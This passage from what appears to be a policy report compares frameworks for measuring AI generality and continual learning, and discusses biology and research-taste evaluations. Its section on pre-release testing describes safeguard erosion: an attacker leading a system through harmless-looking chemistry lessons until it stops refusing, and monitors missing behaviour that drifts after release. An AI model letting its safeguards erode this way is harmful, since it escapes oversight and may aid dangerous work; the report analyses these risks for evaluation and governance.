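| Social interaction | 2 | analysis of well-known systems, including ChatGPT 4o and Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 for symbolic planning programs; language models between 1 and 3 | benchmarks and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | example systems |
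| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | three benchmarks, with an estimate of what each question requires |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | analysis of how the systems work |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications, and judgements of 32 component abilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks, mostly easy ones |
| Robotic intelligence | about 2 | literature, workshops and interviews |

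(Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning.)

The ratings describe the state of the art, which can span several systems. In problem solving, specialised planning software reaches level 2, while language models can take in a level 3 problem stated in everyday words but reliably handle only level 1 kinds of problem. Level 3 in creativity requires surprising outputs. The OECD says recent generative models produce these, but a paragraph later it reports that most generative systems struggle to surprise. Its clearest example of surprising output comes from AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. No single system in 2024 could write like a level 3 system, surprise like AlphaZero and plan like logistics software.

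The OECD fixed the ratings in November 2024 and planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. No update seems to have appeared by December 2026, although the OECD has used the scales to estimate occupations' exposure to AI. The problem-solving entry describes language models as brittle, but AI systems have since proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. The descriptions of the levels may still be useful, but the ratings are too old to quote as current.

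Even an up-to-date rating would be hard to interpret, because most levels combine several dimensions. The language scale has six: how much meaning a system captures, whether it handles speech as well as text, how many languages it covers, and how well it uses knowledge, reasons and learns. A model could write excellent prose in a hundred languages and still fall short of level 5, which requires lifelong learning. At least five other scales also mention learning from experience or feedback at some level: social interaction, problem solving, knowledge, vision and robotic intelligence. This one gap holds down several ratings at once. If a company closed it, AI might rise on several scales in the same year, which would look like a broad advance in understanding people, seeing and speaking.

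The metacognition scale by José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen differs from the other frameworks in describing how much a task requires rather than what a system is like. The lowest level, for instance, includes working out whether a leek soup can be made without cream. Tests then show how demanding a task can be before a system fails. Hernández-Orallo also helped develop ADeLe, which applies the same method to 18 abilities.

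### Ten scores in place of one level

Profiles avoid bundling by scoring each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on.

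| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each score is based on fairly simple tasks, such as naming the missing letter in "do_r", remembering an address from earlier in the day or spotting that a film clip is physically impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues supply descriptions and examples rather than a fixed test, and anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This protects the framework from saturation, but it also means that two graders may disagree. As of August 2026, the project site still listed only these two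 models.

The total rose by 30 points in about two years. A third of the rise came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, so part of what looks like growing intelligence is the ability to take in and produce pictures and sound. The score for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one learns from new experience, didn't change.

Users may not notice that gap because developers work around it with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model with no lasting memory can reread an entire project from a very long prompt each time, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Both workarounds help, but rereading takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it won't be enough for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. They also warn against relying on the total score, because it can hide the same gap. A system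 that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

The equal weights are a choice, as they acknowledge. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 41% and GPT-5 would score 74%. A deeper problem is that addition allows a strength to pay for a weakness. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a replacement built on the generalised mean

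Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where each x is the score on one ability, from 0 to 1, and p sets how far strengths may compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 57%. At p = 0.5 it gives 49%, and as p approaches 0 the result does too, because one of the ten scores is zero. Combining the results over a range of p gives GPT-5 a score of about 24%. (The calculation used an earlier total of 58%.)

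The right rule for combining the scores depends on the use. Adding them up is reasonable for a translation service, where the missing memory can be ignored, but not for a job that consists of learning how one particular office works. Levels of AGI looks at most tasks, and under its rule GPT-5 would be a borderline case because it gets more than half marks in exactly five of the ten abilities. The three rules give different results from the same scores, so an official should probably ask for the ten scores rather than the total.

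### DeepMind's second attempt

In March 2026 Google DeepMind released *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues) to attempt the measurement that its earlier levels framework had left undone. Morris and Shane Legg worked on both frameworks. The new one divides cognition into eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning) and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on the rest.

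Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and a third party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Finally, the evaluators estimate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty, state the uncertainty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

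Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on any of the ten faculties "is likely to struggle in at least some real-world contexts". A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample contains the full range of human ability.

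Burnell and colleagues have not yet tested a real system this way. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the existing tests are public. They want to test whole systems, including any tools, because companies often don't disclose the components and the parts may not be separable. But if a system can search the internet, a history quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They suggest deciding for each test which tools to allow, and giving the human sample the same tools as the system.

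### ADeLe and the prediction of success

An official cannot use any of these frameworks to predict whether a given system will succeed at a task it hasn't been tried on. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) set out to make such predictions with a method called ADeLe ("AI Evaluation with Demand Levels"), described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Nature published in 2026.

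Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, describes the procedure in *ADeLe*. Each test question is scored from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of 18 abilities, including attention, reasoning, metacognition and knowledge of particular fields. For example, simple arithmetic scores low on quantitative reasoning and an Olympiad proof scores high. The researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions and plotted how often each model succeeded at each level of each ability. A model's score for an ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The method resembles how the Epoch Capabilities Index matches models to benchmarks, except that difficulty comes from a written rubric rather than from other models' results.

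To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, the ADeLe Team compares the question's requirements with the model's profile. It measures how well these predictions work by AUROC, which is the probability that the method gives a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the predictions scored 0.88 on new questions from familiar kinds of task and 0.85 on kinds of task the method had not seen before. Across the 15 models, scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on familiar tasks and from 0.73 to 0.85 on unfamiliar ones.

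Microsoft describes the result as roughly 88% accuracy on new tasks. That number seems to be the AUROC for familiar tasks. If so, it is not the percentage of predictions that were correct, and the fairer figure for unfamiliar tasks is a little lower. The result is still impressive. A profile that predicts successes and failures on unseen tasks has a kind of evidence that the OECD's levels and the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues lack.

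The profiles also showed two kinds of progress. Performance on knowledge-heavy tasks depended strongly on a model's size and training, while models trained to reason at length showed clear gains in logic, learning, abstraction and social inference. A better score on a knowledge test may therefore reflect little more than a larger model, so other tests are better suited to detecting a change in kind. The evidence covers three model families, the newest of them from around the start of 2025, and the pattern may not hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026.

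The team also used ADeLe to compare what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their questions require. The best, a science benchmark called SciBench, reached 40% on the team's measure of validity, and nine scored zero, including one called "Reasoning". Such mismatches help to explain why some studies find that AI can reason and others that it can't. Microsoft reports that the same model may score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a hard one.

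### A researcher that does not learn

AI mathematicians are hard to place in any of these frameworks. On the OECD's knowledge, learning and memory scale, level 3 systems write stories, summaries and computer programs. The OECD describes them as adaptable but says they "lack real-time learning capabilities". Level 4 systems "learn incrementally through interaction with the world and other agents", and their typical tasks include housework and supporting the elderly. Level 5 requires "robust real-time adaptation and reasoning", and the first task listed for it is "performing scientific research".

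Suppose a language model whose network stopped changing when its training ended proves a theorem that mathematicians had tried to prove for thirty years, and the next day has no memory of having done so. It has done a level 5 task with what looks like level 3 machinery, but it could not do the housework at level 4.

A mathematician who proved the theorem would certainly be doing research, but proving a conjecture that somebody else has stated is only part of a scientist's work. Scientists also choose which questions to ask and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. Because the level 5 description is about "open-ended cognitive flexibility", one could fairly object that the proof alone is not scientific research, though the OECD does not say how much of a scientist's work a system must do.

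One could also argue that the system is learning. During a long run it tries an approach, sees it fail and tries another, keeping a record in its working text. Burnell and colleagues count learning within a prompt as learning, though they add that a robust system should also retain what it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it a contortion. Under the OECD's wording, it might well count as real-time adaptation, but it is less convincing as incremental learning because the gain is lost once the text is gone.

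Under the OECD's rule, a system at a given level should handle all aspects of the ability up to that level. This one fails at level 4, so it belongs at level 3. That rating does not suit every purpose, because a science ministry that saw "level 3: writes stories and summaries" would badly underestimate what the system can do. It makes sense to record the level 3 rating and the research separately.

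Ordering the levels in a scale like this works only if every system that can do level 5 tasks can also do level 4 tasks. This is not true of machines, though it is roughly true of people, since anyone who can run a laboratory can probably learn to load a dishwasher.

The other frameworks treat the case in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues would score the system zero on memory storage, which would lower its total by at most ten points. On the profile from Burnell and colleagues, it would score high on problem solving and low on at least some kinds of learning, which is probably the most informative description. Morris and colleagues list learning new skills among the tasks of a general system but leave open whether any task is required. They classified ChatGPT as general in 2023, so they can't have meant learning that lasts.

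The case also shows how rating by design differs from rating by results. For the knowledge scale, the OECD's experts looked at how systems work and asked what kinds of storage, retrieval and learning this makes possible. Morris and colleagues reject that approach because they want definitions of AGI to rest on what a system does, not how it does it. But examining a system's design can sometimes show that a capability is absent, whereas Harding and Sharadin's account implies that failed tests can't prove this. For example, if a network is frozen and nothing carries over between sessions, an engineer can rule out lasting learning without running any tests.

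But a system's design is a poor guide to how well it will perform a task. Nobody could have predicted from a language model's design that it would prove theorems. Companies also keep many designs secret, and a small addition, such as a file for notes, can make an earlier analysis wrong. It is therefore best to infer a system's limits from its design and its abilities from its results.

### Whether people are the right measure

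The OECD gives practical reasons for measuring AI against human abilities. These abilities change slowly, so a scale based on them should stay informative as benchmarks are replaced, and officials can relate it to jobs and schools. Hendrycks and colleagues add that people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

But "human level" means different things in different frameworks. Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults, Burnell and colleagues compare them with a cross-section of adults who finished school, and the OECD concedes that its scales vary between average and expert people. Suppose one adult in 200 can draft a sound commercial contract, and an AI system drafts better than half of those people and better than everyone else. It is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it only Competent on Morris and colleagues' scale, but it is above the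 99th percentile of Burnell and colleagues' cross-section.

Requiring a system to be above the human median on all ten faculties at once also raises the standard. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. They are not independent, so the true share is higher, but a system that passed would still be a much better all-rounder than the typical person. A score of 100% in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework likewise requires mastery of every ability on the list, which they distinguish from simply having a college degree.

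The choice of categories is harder to defend than the choice of people. Psychologists found the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities through factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for tests on which the same people do well. The ADeLe Team points out that this works because the pattern of differences among people is stable. The population of AI models changes every few months. The method can't find an ability that every model of a generation has, or that every model lacks, because the models don't differ in it. Studies using factor analysis and similar methods have so far found one, two or three underlying abilities in language models.

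GPT-5's profile shows that inferences that work for people's abilities can fail for a machine. Someone who can understand a long report will normally remember the next day that they read it, so an employer can infer something about memory from a reading test. GPT-5 has full marks for reading and writing but none for storing new memories. This is a reason to test abilities separately, as the profiles do, and to doubt that ten abilities are enough, because a machine may just as easily have one skill under a heading and lack another.

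Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, and note that machines already have senses that people lack, such as the laser ranging used in some cars. Language models also take in text directly rather than through vision. They treat the list as a starting point, to be revised as evidence comes in about which faculties matter for real work.

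Some critics doubt that intelligence can be measured neutrally. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists Attard-Frost's definition of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", by which the people who measure intelligence help to determine what they find. The OECD's choice of scales is an example, since it reflects an interest in work and education. An agency worried about biological weapons would have chosen different scales. The OECD's scales aren't arbitrary, but the interests behind them limit who should use them.

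ADeLe offers a way to make the choice of categories less a matter of taste. It found that the initial list of abilities matters less than one might expect, provided that researchers check which abilities predict success and keep those, whether or not they come from human psychology. It argues that none of the OECD, Hendrycks and DeepMind frameworks has passed such a test, though it grants that the OECD's approach is simpler and may suit policymakers. Because ADeLe is a rival framework, this criticism is not disinterested. Still, asking for such a test seems reasonable, and the OECD could carry one out by using its levels to forecast results on new tasks.

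ADeLe still relies partly on comparison with humans. Its rubrics draw on human psychology, and one of its most predictive dimensions, Volume, represents how long a task would take a person. Measuring tasks in human time helps officials judge whether AI could take over work that people do now. Comparison with humans is less helpful where AI already outperforms them. AlphaFold received the top rating in Levels of AGI in 2023, and a successor that made a tenth as many errors would get the same rating.

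## Learning after release

AI systems score lower on several of the frameworks above because they don't keep what they learn. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a system's release, would remove this weakness. Whether any system does this yet depends on what counts as learning and how recent the evidence is, because the results changed a good deal in the second half of 2026.

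### Where a system keeps what it learns

A language model first learns in training, when its developer adjusts the network's weights (parameters) using huge amounts of data. Experience after release can also affect its behavior, and *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts these effects by how long they last. Within a conversation, the model's input for each reply includes the earlier turns, so a correction usually holds until the conversation ends. A store outside the network, such as a chatbot's memory or an agent's folder of notes, carries information from one conversation to the next. Some experimental systems also change their own weights in response to what happens in use.

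The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, puts stored memory and weight changes into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes in θ or s. If the weights are frozen, learning changes only s.

People disagree about which of these to call continual learning, partly because the term is older than chatbots. Researchers found in 1989 that a neural network trained on one task after another tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In that line of research, learning means changing the network's weights. *Position*, a 2026 governance paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, still says that continual learning typically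 requires changing the weights, and that forgetting is why current language models are largely static. The *Continual Learning Exam* also counts stored notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues go furthest and include adaptation within a conversation. They exclude new versions from the developer and one-off retraining ordered by a user, since neither happens automatically.

If learning after release must produce a lasting improvement, stored memory and weight changes can count, but learning within a conversation doesn't. The distinction is less clear in long runs. When an agent's working text outgrows what the model can read at once, the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. The agent then relies on something much like a stored note, even though it is still in the same session.

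Suppose an AI clerk in a building permit office has frozen weights and can improve only its file of notes. It records that one applicant has moved house and that the fire department rejects plans without a scale bar, and it updates its checklist to include the scale bar. The address is a fact to look up, and Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish such facts from capabilities, which apply across many tasks. The checklist should improve the clerk's work on applications it has never seen. An evaluator can test this by giving the clerk new applications with and without the file. If the clerk does better with the file, it has learned something, in the same sense that an office learns when it improves its manual.

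This seems to count as a limited form of continual learning. The clerk can keep only what it can put into words, and can use a note only if it finds it in time. If a new model writes better notes than its predecessor on its first day, that is not continual learning, because the skill came from training. A regulator can read a file of notes, or have it deleted, far more easily than a change in the weights. But a company can also copy a useful file to thousands of other clerks in seconds.

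### The tiers and results of the Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam* describes five tiers of continual learning, based mostly on how much the system decides for itself:

| Tier | What the system does |
|---|---|
| T1 | Learns by fixed rules that say what to learn from, when to update and what to keep |
| T2 | Makes those decisions itself, within one family of tasks and for goals that people set |
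| T3 | Adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields and carries useful knowledge across |
| T4 | Designs its own investigations of a research problem that people supply, and reuses what it has verified |
| T5 | Chooses which research problems to pursue |

Each tier requires everything below it. Current products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex have the fixed memory routines of T1, and they show signs of T2 when they choose what to write down. This order has the same problem as the OECD's scale for knowledge, learning and memory, since a frozen model can do much of the work of T4 without the lasting learning that T1 requires. The tiers also measure how independently a system improves, rather than how much, so a T1 system with well-chosen rules might improve more than a T2 system that chooses badly.

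The exam contains 120 tasks by more than 50 professionals, covering 89 occupational roles. Each task is a chain of five assignments. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chip, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the security of the result, and writes up the faults for customers. Later assignments draw on earlier ones, and the agent must pass each one to unlock the next. If it fails one, the rest of the chain also counts as failed.

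The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and scaffold. The models' weights were frozen, but notes and other stored knowledge carried over from task to task. In one run, agents had a single submission per assignment. In another, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirement it had missed and could try once more. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, passed 42.2% of the assignments in the first run and 47.7% in the second, when it finished 28 of the 120 chains. The second chance raised pass rates by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 27.0% to 40.2%. The scaffold also made a difference, with six models averaging 28.2% in one and 16.8% in another when allowed a second chance.

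These scores for long professional jobs are weak evidence about learning. The median share of chains still unbroken fell from 62.5% after the first assignment to 8.3% after the fifth. A similar drop would occur if the pass rate stayed constant, since an agent that learned nothing and passed each assignment with probability 0.625 would finish 0.625⁵, or 9.5%, of the chains. The later assignments also have longer checklists, so some learning could be offsetting the extra difficulty. The *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that its two runs measure the combined effect of feedback and an extra attempt. To isolate the effect of retained knowledge, the researchers would have to compare each agent's results with those from an otherwise identical run in which its stored knowledge was wiped before every task.

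The grading adds uncertainty. An AI grader agreed with human judgements on 96.86% of checklist items, but an assignment has about 27 items and the agent must satisfy all of them to pass. If the grader's errors were independent, it would judge all 27 correctly only about 42% of the time. Many errors wouldn't change the result, since work that fails several items fails anyway, and errors probably cluster. Even so, a gain of a few points is weak evidence.

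### A board game played again and again

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* comes closer to isolating learning. An AI agent plays the opening segment of a wilderness adventure game, ten times by default. The segment has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI chose the game because it needs little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The agent gets the rules and a folder for notes, and only the better of its last two games counts.

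The first results were poor. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on 1 July, three leading models showed no improvement over 30 games. The game wears players down through "fatigue", which removes cards from their deck until the day ends. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and random play costs 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which left them about half as many rounds a day as the expert. They also tried few of the 32 broad types of deck, although most of their games were for practice. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the trouble was not just in writing good notes. (A more explicit guide later helped more.)

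An outside auditor, Generality Labs, found the game well made but thought the test brought out too little of the models' ability to learn. The agents left contradictions in their notes, for example, and nothing forced them to tidy up. Epoch AI refused to force them, on the ground that keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure. But it did add a control, in which a model plays only twice and must score at once:

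learning score = best of two games after practice − best of two games without practice

This separates a good learner from a model that plays well from the start. The July audit found learning scores that were negative or indistinguishable from zero, but that finding was out of date within half a year. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* then reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

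These results come from only one game, and the size of the gains is less certain than their direction. Changing only the point at which the software summarises old text moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is as large as most of the October gains from practice. The comparison with people is also uneven. A person can play a game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI compares each recruited player's first two games with their last two. The early games didn't count towards the result, which may have lowered the starting scores and inflated human learning. If so, the models are even closer to people than they appear. As models get better at the game, they will also have less left to learn. A model that scores 19 without practice can gain at most two objectives.

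Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it let players bypass the travel and fatigue that the test is supposed to involve. The ban makes sense for measuring general skill at the game, but the original rules may be more informative about dangerous capabilities, because a hacker needs only one trick that works. Epoch AI plans to keep running the game under both sets of rules.

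### Whether learning defeats testing before release

These results matter for policy because of an argument that runs as follows:

1. Decisions to release an AI system rest on tests carried out before release.
2. Those tests describe a fixed system.
3. A system that learns is not fixed.
4. So the tests no longer bound what the system can do.

The first step is mostly true. Goemans and colleagues observe that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on assessing and reducing risks before release, and that many laws have the same focus. But exceptions are becoming more common. For instance, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep monitoring their models once they are on the market.

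The second step needs more qualification. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that testers examine specially trained variants, versions without safety training, and long conversations, as well as the exact version that will go on sale. But the tests still rely on the released system behaving much the same for every user and in every month, unless somebody deliberately changes it.

The bound was never tight in any case. Goemans and colleagues describe gains that come from outside the model: more computing power during use, better scaffolds, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. A developer can't anticipate every system that others will build around its model. Some critics reply that the underlying model still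 limits what any scaffold can achieve, and most of the striking examples do use leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept that models still need to be tested, but argue that more people can reach dangerous results as widely available models improve.

A system that learns also changes through ordinary use, without anyone having to build anything, and each user's copy may change differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that becomes skilled at breaking into computer systems while helping a security researcher with legitimate work. They also consider an attacker who leads a system through a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

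The third step is true of any system with a memory, but it matters what changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, or what it tends to do, which can change without any gain in skill. Their best evidence comes from training. Rewarding one model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often, and training models on narrow kinds of misconduct made them misbehave more widely. Long conversations already weaken some models' safeguards. But the paper argues mostly by analogy that similar problems are plausible with stored notes.

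A system can change after release and still stay within its bound if testers left enough room, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. If testers find a capability of C before release and know that practice in use can add at most g, then C + g is still a bound. In July, EBR-bench suggested that g was close to zero for that game. By October, g was as much as five objectives out of 21, and nobody knows the equivalent for hacking.

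Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, which requires reliable success under only one setup, suggests another objection. If the model's notes are part of the setup, then a frozen model that succeeds after ten games had the capability all along. Practice only produced the notes that bring it out, and a tester could in theory have supplied them at the start. This objection is weaker when the weights change, because the result is arguably a new model. It also doesn't help testers much, since they can't try every possible set of notes. The better conclusion is that a test before release doesn't show the limits of what a learning system can do unless the test includes a period of learning.

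### Restoring the bound

A company can recover some of the control by treating learning as a series of updates. If it collects experience centrally and changes its model once a month, it can test each version before anyone uses it, as it would test a new release. This doesn't work when millions of copies learn separately, because nobody can run a full set of tests on each copy after every session.

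Limits on memory work when each copy of a system learns separately. A developer can stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where its behaviour is predictable, or restore an earlier state when something looks wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend both, but they don't dwell on the useful learning that is lost. An AI permit clerk whose memory file is wiped every month loses what it learned about scale bars along with anything dangerous, and its employer will want the limit raised. People who download a model and run it themselves can remove the limits.

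Monitoring is the most flexible remedy and the least proven. Filters on a system's output will continue to catch plainly harmful text, but developers tune their monitors to the version they released, so the monitors may miss new behaviour or detect it too late. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose letting copies of a system learn for a long time in a sandbox (a closed test environment) from cooperative and hostile simulated users. Evaluators would pause the learning at intervals to test each copy's abilities and tendencies. They could then train a second program on these records to predict how a copy in real use will change.

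The predictions could fail for two reasons. Small differences in early experience might grow until forecasts become useless, as happens with the weather. Or the system might have several stable patterns of behaviour, with every sandbox run ending in a harmless one and some rare sequence of events leading to a harmful one. No number of good runs could rule out either problem, though a single bad run would prove it real. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat both as open empirical questions and propose starting with the memory features already on the market.

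Together, these measures can probably restore a useful bound for systems that learn through notes, though a narrower one than before. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a given actor could get out of a model with given resources in a given time, instead of what the model can do. Approval for a learning system could be limited in the same way, say to 100 sessions with one user, and extended only after new tests.

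### What to measure

An evaluator who wants to support such an approval should start by measuring improvement per attempt. This requires testing the same system with and without its accumulated experience, as Epoch AI does, and doing so at several points, because a gain of five objectives after two games shows faster learning than the same gain after fifty. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses a related measure, the number of actions a system takes in an unfamiliar environment. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, which a count of completed environments would not have shown.

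To test retention, the evaluator gives the system unrelated work for a while, then retests it on the original task and checks whether older skills have declined. The delay is necessary because a system that improves over ten consecutive games may lose the benefit once other notes displace the useful ones.

A test of transfer needs later tasks that differ from the earlier ones but share something worth learning with them. *Continual Learning Bench* does this with tasks in six fields that share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy. Transfer matters most for dangerous capabilities, because practice on harmless tasks might improve a dangerous one that nobody was practising.

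Drift in behaviour needs its own tests, because a system can become more skilled and less careful at the same time, and a score for skill alone would show only the progress. The evaluator can repeat a fixed set of safety tests after, say, 10, 50 and 100 sessions, switching learning off during each test so that the system doesn't learn from it. Several copies should go through different experiences, some of them hostile. The worst copy's result matters more than the average result, since a company with a million users will have many copies more unusual than any in the sandbox.

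## Knowledge, expertise and judgement

A system that has learned a great deal, before or after its release, may still be little more than a very large reference work. A damp wall illustrates what an expert adds. An encyclopaedia lists the usual causes, such as leaks, ground water rising through the brickwork, and moist air condensing on cold plaster. Somebody still has to work out that condensation is probably the cause when a particular wall is wet only in winter and only behind a wardrobe. A plasterer can tell by feel when fresh plaster is ready to smooth, but would have trouble explaining how. This kind of practical know-how, which people use every day but find hard to write down, is called tacit knowledge. A good surveyor might also tell the owner to move the wardrobe, leave the wall alone and spend the money on the roof, which takes judgement about what is worth doing.

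### From looking things up to applying them

A reference work supplies facts and leaves the rest to its reader, however many facts it holds. The ADeLe Team found that larger language models do better on knowledge-heavy tasks. Holding more facts, however, is only a difference in degree.

A system seems to change from a reference work to an adviser when it can apply its knowledge to a particular case. To use the encyclopaedia, the homeowner must know which entry to read and which details of the wall matter. An adviser can start from a clumsy description, ask whether any furniture stands against the wall, and name the cause. This is a new kind of task, and a system that can do it weakens the common assumption that technical knowledge in a library is of little use to people without training. The change need not happen in every subject at once, since a system could be a good adviser on damp walls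 and still be only a reference work on tax law.

An evaluator can separate recall from application by giving a system the same cases twice, the second time with all the relevant facts in the prompt. Suppose it solves 40% of the cases without the facts and 45% with them. Missing facts then account for only about 5 percentage points of its failures. In most of the 55% it still fails, the system had the facts it needed but could not apply them, unless the cases themselves were faulty.

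One recent test comes close to measuring application alone, because the agent is given the written knowledge at the start. SecureBio, an independent group that tests AI models for biological risks, describes the test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026. The agent had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers that describe them. A version of the model without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the tool, and in some cases did better than the published results.

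AI systems have done less well at everyday office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, so a system can know more than any employee and still not be good enough to do the employee's job. Office work may be harder for AI systems partly because workers often have to find out what result to aim for, whereas a scientific paper specifies it.

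### Know-how that is hard to write down

Biologists learn much of what they know by working in the laboratory, and evaluators have paid close attention to this practical knowledge because it could be misused. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions drawn from research and practical laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on it, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model did about equally well on a newer version that is harder to pass by using shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain its lead.

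The low expert score is a reason to interpret the results cautiously. People who get nearly four questions in five wrong can presumably still run experiments, so the test must miss much of what makes them competent at the bench. Whoever writes a question about a failed experiment has already noticed what matters and decided which details to mention. A beginner in a laboratory has to do both before asking an AI system anything, and then has to carry out the answer by hand. The test therefore shows how well a system advises someone who describes the problem well, and it can cover only know-how that somebody has put into words.

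The latest scores don't suggest a sudden change either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, but lower on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biology. SecureBio found mixed changes and no "distinct step change" in biological capabilities.

The scores also leave out every question the model refused to answer. A model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 37 of the other 60 right scores 62%, although it helped with only 37 of the 100. The 61% comes from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off. SecureBio points out that such a score does not describe how much help a user would get from the product with its normal safeguards.

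### Judgement about experiments and judgement about proposals

An AI system can give excellent answers and still leave people to decide which questions are worth asking. Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026, TasteVal and TASTE, test whether AI systems can make some of those decisions in research. Their results seem to be opposite.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark tests the last two on eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test describes an experiment to a separate AI agent, which carries it out and reports back, and the system then decides what to try next. The system never writes code itself, and the agent always runs on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Each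 attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

The researchers recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best attempt on each as the human baseline. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The main measure is

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach score s / chip hours the model needed to reach s

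where s is the final score of whichever attempt ended lower. If the expert finished at that score after 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

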